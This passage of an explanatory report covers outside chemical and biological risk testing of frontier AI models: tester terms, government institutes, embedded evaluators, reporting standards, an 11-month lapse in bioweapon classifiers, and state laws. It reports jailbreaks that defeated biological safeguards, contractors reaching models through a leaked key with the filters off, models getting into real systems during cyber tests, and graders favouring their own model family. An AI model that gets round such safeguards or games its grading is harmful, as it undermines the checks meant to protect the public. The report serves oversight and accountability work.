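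- **Pay.** OpenAI offers all its testers money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result.
- **Publication.** Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, and one contract excerpt classes the outputs of unreleased models, and the contract's own terms, as confidential.

Another excerpt exempts research on the version OpenAI has released to the public. A biologist who finds a serious problem before launch can't announce it alone, but may be able to repeat the test on the released version and publish the result. By then the model is already publicly available, and its safeguards may hide the ability the biologist first saw.

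The review sometimes includes non-scientific staff. METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for software skills, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

None of the excerpts gives testers the power to delay a release. The findings go to the company's decision-makers, so a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous has to persuade them to delay it.

### The US institute

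The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. Its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that its core work stayed largely the same and covers biosecurity, chemical weapons and hacking.

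In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Private evaluators would find this kind of chem-bio testing the hardest to match.

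Government testing is also hard for the public to assess. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models not yet released, but didn't give results or say how many concerned chemistry or biology. An earlier report, published jointly by the US and UK institutes in November 2024, was more informative. It covered tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biological ability and safeguards, in which publicly known jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most cases.

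CAISI's position is insecure. It has no permanent legal standing, and Tom's Hardware reported that officials pushed out one director after four days. The agreements are voluntary, and the announcement mentions no power to hold a model back. The government has other ways to do that. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that the government had Anthropic's best model, Fable, switched off for a few weeks in June 2026.

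The unpublished testing framework that the White House finalised in August may add little to testing for chemical and biological risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described it as a way to test hacking ability.

### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took its present name in February 2025, when the government said the institute would focus on risks to security, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. It isn't a regulator and depends on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models.

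UK AISI's best-documented chem-bio work with a developer concerns safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming of the company's protections against biological misuse. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the institute received internal policy documents, prototypes and model versions with some protections removed, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. It could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. They met weekly, and the institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement and the training of its models.

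This arrangement makes the testing less independent but more useful to the developer. Testers who can see how a filter works will find more flaws in it than testers who can't, and the developer can fix them before an attacker finds them. The public learns much less, because a count of vulnerability reports doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

In December 2025 the institute reported that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That is a large improvement, though seven hours of expert work wouldn't stop a determined group. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

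### Specialist organisations and contractors

Published accounts of recent models mention several private organisations. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's comparison for GPT-5 and on hugobowne's summary, in *SecureBio*, of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

| Organisation | Model | Chem-bio work |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-5 | Ran question sets, agent tasks and long-form tests, and red-teamed the model by hand |
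| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | Tried to break its biological safeguards and the safeguards of the whole system |
| Gray Swan | GPT-5 | Hosted attempts to find jailbreaks for biological weapons |
| SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Claude Mythos Preview | Helped Anthropic build long virology tasks |
| SecureBio | Claude Mythos Preview | Helped build the virology question set and the test of evading DNA-order screening |

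The last two rows of the table describe a different service from the first three. When SecureBio writes a test and Anthropic runs it, Anthropic still controls the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the model version. An outside author improves the questions but doesn't check how the company used them.

Much of the industry relies on tests written by outsiders. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was among the three most common sets, so a gap in what it measures would affect several companies' evaluations.

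### Which companies let outsiders test before release

The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers outside testing of models released in 2025. Much of it is based on companies' survey responses.

| Company and model | Outside chem-bio testing | Most open version supplied | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes, by named private groups and both institutes | Helpful-only or base model | Two to three weeks |
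| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, on CBRN, by unnamed groups | Safety filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Testers and subjects not named | Helpful-only or base model | More than five weeks |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Listed tests concern misalignment | Early version | Not given |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Listed tests concern other risks | Helpful-only or base model | Not given |
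| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | Not given | Not given |

xAI looks generous on time and access, but since it named no testers, nobody outside can ask them what they found. OpenAI gave less time and disclosed far more. Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods, then handed over their data, and the company's staff rated the severity of the answers and wrote the reports.

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risk, although it gave outside groups a near-final version to assess for several other risks, according to *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique from September. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that the model probably falls below CB-2, but they think this judgment needs independent verification because it rests largely on a few experts' opinions.

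One proposed remedy is to give an outside assessor all the private data behind a finding, answer its questions, and let it publish a conclusion. SecureBio had already done something similar in a pilot review of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Anthropic's current policy can require such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and has redactions so extensive that readers can't judge the conclusion for themselves. A model that crossed CB-2 alone wouldn't trigger the requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review in other cases, and the company says it is working towards making reviews routine.

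### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders who test a finished model can't see how the company behaves. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed an 11-month gap in which its biological weapons classifiers didn't cover exchanges with contractors. Outsiders could not have found this gap by putting questions to the model.

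On 12 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, with evaluators given access like an employee's.

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. By 15 October, six employees of METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

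Chem-bio risk is a smaller part of the programme. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's task in October was to review the chem-bio chapter of the August Risk Report, which checks Anthropic's reasoning but doesn't by itself include new tests of a model. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider wider access and publication rights afterwards.

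METR's reviews show what the higher tier might add. METR has published separate assessments of the August report's chapters on misalignment and automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A biosecurity group that needs approval to publish would find it harder to criticize a report so directly.

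OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four will study whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect it if they didn't. None has been assigned chemical or biological work. Apollo's project is described in the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a four-month stay by six people, with a right to explain publicly what limited their work.

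Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

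Staff may still hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

The two embedded programmes' emphasis on misbehaving models is understandable after that summer, but it leaves them weakest on one of the risks that companies first promised to have outsiders test. An embedded biosecurity team could check whether classifiers were switched on, read the red-teamers' full notes and see which tests the company ran but didn't report.

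### Access, payment and secrecy

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that limited access, information and time make outside tests less rigorous and their results less certain. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of SecureBio recalled someone at an AI company saying that outsiders were very slow and that the company was far better at eliciting a model's abilities. The company may well be better at this, since its staff work with the model every day. But its advantage is partly a result of the limits on outsiders, because an evaluator who gets two weeks with an unfamiliar model has little chance to become good at using it.

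Companies also have sound security reasons to limit access. Their safeguards are meant to keep the public from using a helpful-only model with strong biology skills, and every additional tester could misuse the model or lose a password. Testers usually reach the model through the company's servers, so they can't copy its weights, but they may still get dangerous answers from it. Some companies keep no record of what testers ask, which keeps the questions private but makes misuse harder to notice.

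Outside tests can go wrong even when no one intends harm. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and set new requirements for testers after its models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

These risks can justify vetting people, securing their equipment and supplying the unguarded model only to those who need it. They are a weaker reason to keep access short, since a vetted team is hardly more dangerous in its sixth week than in its second. Evaluators can also reduce the risk themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which withholds information from most of METR's own staff. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing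 Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI is working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to test AI systems while keeping the data confidential.

Payment is a harder problem, because even a fee that doesn't depend on the result leaves the tester hoping for another contract. Accenture has a further interest because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which is paying for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Refusing all payment would exclude small groups without donors, and chemical and biological testing needs expensive specialists. Government institutes avoid the problem of fees, but a company that disliked their findings could stop cooperating.

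Secrecy is easiest to defend for the details of a chem-bio test. If a model solves a real problem in weapons development, both the question and the transcript should stay private. But the contracts also cover other information, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from knowing who tested the model, for how long, whether its safeguards were off, what the testers couldn't examine, and whether they agreed with the company's finding. METR and Apollo have won the right to disclose much of this about misalignment, but in October SecureBio still needed Anthropic's permission to disclose it about biological weapons.

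## What companies publish, and how far they have kept their commitments

Most people who want to judge a company's chem-bio tests can't run the model without its safeguards or question the testers, so they depend on the model report, in which the developer describes the tests and safeguards. The 2023 White House commitments called for such reports but left most of their contents open, so companies have decided for themselves how much to explain.

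### What a reader needs to judge a result

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for these reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The group, which includes staff of METR and the test maker SecureBio, consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six categories. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise.

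| Group | What the company should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The feared user, weapon and ability; scores that would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and answer | A score means little unless the reader knows what it is supposed to predict |
| Test construction and grading | Number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed | Errors in the key and rigid or lenient marking distort scores |
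| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | A low score may reflect refusals or weak prompting |
| Performance | Average and best scores, number of runs, margins of error, results under other conditions | A single run can be lucky or unlucky |
| Baseline | People's scores, who they were and how they worked, or a reason for using another comparison | Readers can relate a human score to real ability |
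| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed before release, disagreements | Readers can see how the results led to the decision |

McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of using scores to rule a danger in or out. A company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that its model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would only mean that more testing is needed, because multiple-choice questions are easier than helping in a real laboratory.

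The company must also disclose whether it set the level before or after running the test. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic made the "high concern" level in its test of evading DNA-order screening much harder to reach. The September result is more convincing if Anthropic chose the new level before it saw the scores, so this disclosure would help readers judge the result.

The number of questions determines how precise a score can be. On a 33-question test, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. On a test ten times as long, the margin would be about five points.

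When an AI model grades the answers, the company should name the grader, describe its instructions and report whether anyone checked its marks against experts' marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and gave them higher scores. In a test of dangerous ability, that bias would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

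All of this has to appear in the model report itself. A company that uses a public benchmark must repeat the human scores even if the original paper gives them, so that readers have the evidence in one place.

STREAM measures only how well a company describes its tests, so a poor test can earn full marks if the description lets readers see that it is poor. The standard covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance for red-teaming and human uplift trials. It therefore applies least directly to the expert judgments behind findings on novel weapons.

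### Three model reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three then settled differences by discussion or, occasionally, a vote. Only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The three sent their findings to the companies and considered any objections before finishing.

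Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives. For example, a company describes either human or automated graders. A test with one kind of grader and a human baseline has 23 applicable criteria, the total that Reed and colleagues use.

Individual tests fell well short of that total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for one with long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

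The companies did better collectively than individually. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Competitors had therefore already published much of the information that individual reports left out.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were sample questions, full elicitation details, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

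Other omissions affected how readers would interpret the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not see how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) than Gemini.

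OpenAI used an easier multiple-choice version of the VCT, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, which requires a model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but readers could not have known that the improvement from o1 to o3 might not show up in that format. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have been expected to follow it.

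Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons. Without sample questions, readers couldn't tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan and reason.

The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the omissions didn't break its rules. Because Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, their findings probably make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was. The researchers had all helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others could score the same reports differently.

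### A 2026 system card against the same list

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives much of this information for the RNA task that Dyno Therapeutics built: what success would show, the working time, the approximate token limit, the number of attempts, the results under a second set of conditions, and who made up the human comparison group.

Dyno keeps its sequences private, which makes a sample question harder to provide, but an altered or partly hidden example could still show readers what the task involves.

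Anthropic also disclosed that its helpful-only version may have performed worse than the finished model. If a company doesn't test the version it releases, STREAM requires it to estimate this difference, and a brief description in words is enough.

Anthropic updated its version of the VCT but kept the old expert baseline, so comparing the score with that baseline is fair only if the updated test is about as difficult as the original.

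The step from scores to a conclusion is the hardest to check. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 despite its strong automated scores, mainly because red-teamers observed weaknesses. That decision may be correct, but the company's policy doesn't specify any combination of results that would have required the opposite one.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. A company could depart from this set if new information gave it good reason to. Anthropic could publish such a set without returning to the fixed tests it abandoned in 2024, and readers would at least see when it departed from it.

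### What companies withhold

STREAM doesn't penalise a company for leaving out details that could help an attacker, as long as the company confirms in the report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party supplies a statement about them. Readers then know that the details exist and that someone outside the company has seen them.

Redaction can also be partial. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample question and hid the pathogen, the modification and most of the answer. Readers can still see that the task requires a step-by-step laboratory protocol, that the answer runs to many hundreds of words, and that the question is about average in difficulty.

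Without a note or outside statement, a reader must judge whether the missing detail could plausibly be dangerous. The number of questions, the experts' qualifications and the number of runs would hardly help an attacker, so security is a poor explanation for leaving them out. Elicitation is harder to judge, because a prompt that draws dangerous help from a model might be useful to an attacker and may also be a trade secret. Reed and colleagues recommend giving the full method to an outsider who can confirm that it followed good practice.

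The White House commitments let companies leave out results that are risky to publish without saying that they did. The EU's Model Report gives the regulator almost everything, but it does not solve this problem for the public.

Anthropic tried a stronger arrangement in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covers sabotage by its models. The company said it had redacted passages that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. It showed all of the redacted text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

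### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced in 2026, cover the company's conduct as well as its models. Each describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic's current policy requires the reports to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and discuss noteworthy cases where the company's practice departed from what it had described before.

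Anthropic may redact material for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or personal privacy. It promises to mark every redaction and to try to explain it briefly, but warns that many explanations will be very general. Anthropic lists one appendix in the contents of the February 2026 report only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell from the listing what kind of information is missing.

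Anthropic's staff are another check. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted final report, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. They may notice that the public version is misleading when an outsider would not, but they would be challenging their own employer.

The rules for a full outside review are stricter:

- Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability evaluations. They can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can have no close personal relationship with anyone there.
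- The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.
- Anthropic shares the report with reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and removes only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.
- Reviewers are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, on the conclusions and on whether the redactions were reasonable. Beyond protecting confidential information, they can publish what they like.

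These rules would give a biosecurity group much more freedom to publish than SecureBio had in October 2026. But a chem-bio finding alone doesn't trigger a full review, though the trust has been able to request one since Anthropic changed the policy in April 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't requested one for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

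Access to unpublished material gave METR more evidence for its review of the February report's chapter on automated research. METR used five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a serious failure in the safeguards Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to Anthropic's models, as Constantin reported.

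About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the people with basic technical training described in its lower threshold. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

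The cause was a software setting intended for internal use. It turned off the classifiers' blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of the affected conversations.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They found a few possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

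Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The search supports that conclusion, but staff read only 92 of the flagged transcripts, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic also took the gap as a sign that other similar problems were more likely to exist.

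Constantin also describes a smaller failure on the same platforms. A few contractors obtained an access key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

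Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February Risk Report. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. Anyone who relied on the original rating had no way to find the error. The public learned of it only because Anthropic investigated its own systems and published the result, as its policy on changed or failed safeguards requires.

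### Scores for keeping the commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about each of the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Scores were lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

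The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The overall scores also combine chem-bio testing with subjects such as watermarking, so OpenAI's 83% is not a score for its biology tests alone. The study measures accountability better than safety. Its main recommendation is therefore that companies disclose how they keep their promises, in a form that others can verify.

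Anthropic's public *voluntary commitments* page links the company's practices to the pledges they relate to, including the one made at Seoul. The page makes the company's claims easier to find, but outsiders still have to verify them.

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework by early 2025. METR counted twelve published policies, ten from the 16 original signatories and two from Magic and Nvidia, which joined the pledge later. The six original signatories not on METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

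One of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months and published one in August 2025, about three months late. Counting published policies also doesn't measure their quality, so Anthropic's detailed procedure and xAI's limit on answers to restricted queries count equally.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has experts grade developers on a broader range of evidence. In its July 2025 index, only three of the seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological terrorism. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D-. Meta had signed both the White House and Seoul pledges, so signing them did not reliably indicate how much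 a company would do.

### Models released before their reports

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model report. It told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental, had tested the model for safety, and would publish a report when the model became generally available. It published a short report in April. The version that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated 27 June, three months after the public release.

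Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, according to TIME, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Google's distinction between experimental and general release matters little for misuse, since a person seeking dangerous help can use either kind of release. The distinction also allows a company to postpone a report by labelling a product experimental.

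OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments give this defence some support, because they cover only models more powerful overall than the existing frontier, and OpenAI already had more capable models. Readers still had to rely on OpenAI's own classification of GPT-4.1.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when it was among the most capable models available, and published its model card in August. An adviser to the company said that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but outsiders could not see the results at launch. xAI had never joined the White House commitments, so only the looser transparency terms of the Seoul pledge applied.

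All three omissions became public within weeks because anyone could see that a document was missing. Anthropic's classifiers failed for 11 months without outsiders noticing, even though the company published extensive reports during that time.

### Whether voluntary promises work

The evidence that the pledges changed companies' behaviour is strongest for Seoul. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published frontier safety policies in February 2025, the month of the summit that was the deadline, and the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The White House pledge also had practical effects. Companies set up the Frontier Model Forum days later, and the forum went on to help pay for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so there might have been much less evidence without the pledges.

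OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for chemical and biological risks before the White House announcement, so companies that cared about the problem would probably have done some testing without the pledges. The pledges helped spread the practice and gave outsiders a reason to expect published results.

Critics argue that a promise is worth little if the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its general promise to pause is the clearest example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

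The revision of CB-2 bears more directly on testing. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The February threshold depended partly on whether a model could "significantly help" such people. Anthropic's statement doesn't prove that its models would have crossed the old threshold, which also required more extreme potential damage. But the revision removed the question of significant help, which Anthropic would have found difficult to answer.

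In his commentary on the August report, thezvi expects companies to change a threshold, or work around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger even if the model is technically below the threshold. He credits Anthropic and OpenAI with good release decisions so far, and accepts that rules sometimes need to become more lenient. But he objects that companies change them too easily when a release is approaching, which is when they are most likely to rationalise.

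A promise fixed in advance is a stronger protection than trust in a company's judgment, because a future chief executive may judge differently. But a strict promise based on a bad test causes its own problems, so companies have good reasons to revise their policies, though much less reason to be the only ones who judge whether a revision weakens a policy.

Under its policy, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, but would not assess substantive outcomes, such as whether a model belonged below CB-2.

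The evidence suggests that voluntary commitments have led companies to test and disclose more, but there is much less reason to think they would make a company accept a commercial loss. In the best-documented chemical and biological cases, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the companies responded to precautionary findings by strengthening safeguards at launch, not by withholding the product. Those safeguards were a real gain, but the cases don't show whether companies would keep promises that cost them more.

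Companies could make changes to their thresholds easier to judge by assessing current models under both the old and new wording. Anthropic did something similar when it updated the VCT and published several models' scores on both versions. Assessing models under both versions of CB-2 would have shown whether the May 2026 rewrite changed any model's classification.

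## Laws that make the commitments binding, and developers outside them

Three US states have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a frontier safety policy and follow it. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's and the first part of Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three follow the same template. The laws make a voluntary practice mandatory, but they don't specify which tests for chemical and biological misuse a company must run or what result is acceptable.

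### Who is covered, and how weapons enter the definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. President Biden's revoked executive order used the same figure. Most of the California law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

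The term "catastrophic risk" covers chemical and biological weapons. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fall into one of several listed categories, the first of which is a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon.

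The casualty figure, which OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also uses, is low enough to cover a chemical attack on one crowded building. "Expert-level" is harder to apply because the laws don't specify whether the person receiving the help is a novice or a scientist. Help at the level of a good graduate student might also be enough for some attackers without being expert-level.

The definition includes a baseline, which several company thresholds lack. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". To show that its model adds nothing, a company can therefore cite textbooks and websites, but not the same help from a competitor's chatbot.

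### What companies must publish

All three laws require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews both before release, and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. California's law requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" these subjects, while New York's amended RAISE Act, contained in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires it to describe "in detail" how the company handles them.

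By the time the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside involvement, which it can do in a system card. Because the law requires only summaries, a company could probably comply while publishing much less than the STREAM checklist recommends, leaving out the number of questions, the elicitation method and the experts' scores.

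Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Unlike the 2023 White House commitments, the laws require companies to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
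| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

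The disclosure statement is a form of registration that names a company's main owners and contacts. New York requires one too, and neither state asks for test results in it.

All three laws let the state's attorney general seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework, but the amounts are small. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU can fine up to 3%. The fine alone would not deter a company that stood to earn hundreds of millions from an early launch, although a lawsuit over bioweapons safeguards would cost it more than the fine.

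These laws are milder than some earlier bills and drafts. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after agreeing on changes with the legislature, which brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version dropped an audit requirement from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

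### A company that weakens its threshold

Suppose a company's published framework says it won't release a model that raises novices' success rate on a harmless stand-in laboratory task by 10 percentage points or more, and its new model raises the rate by 15 points. If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its framework, and each of the three states can seek a penalty once that state's law applies. But suppose the company instead raises the limit to 20 points on 1 March and releases the model the next day.

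This appears to be legal in California. SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, which now sets the limit at 20. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so the justification could come out on 31 March, four weeks after the launch. The attorney general might argue that the published limit still applied on 2 March, but the Act doesn't state this.

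The state would have to look for a fault in how the company made the change. A framework must explain what triggers an update, so a company that had promised to consult outside biologists first would have to do so. The company's justification also must not be materially misleading. The state would have a case if the company cited new research but internal messages showed that the launch date was the reason. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, so the case would fail if the staff sincerely and reasonably believed that the old limit was too strict.

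New York's law leads to the same result, except that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, require a company that changes a threshold to report how its current models perform under the old one. That would reveal the 15-point result but wouldn't stop the release.

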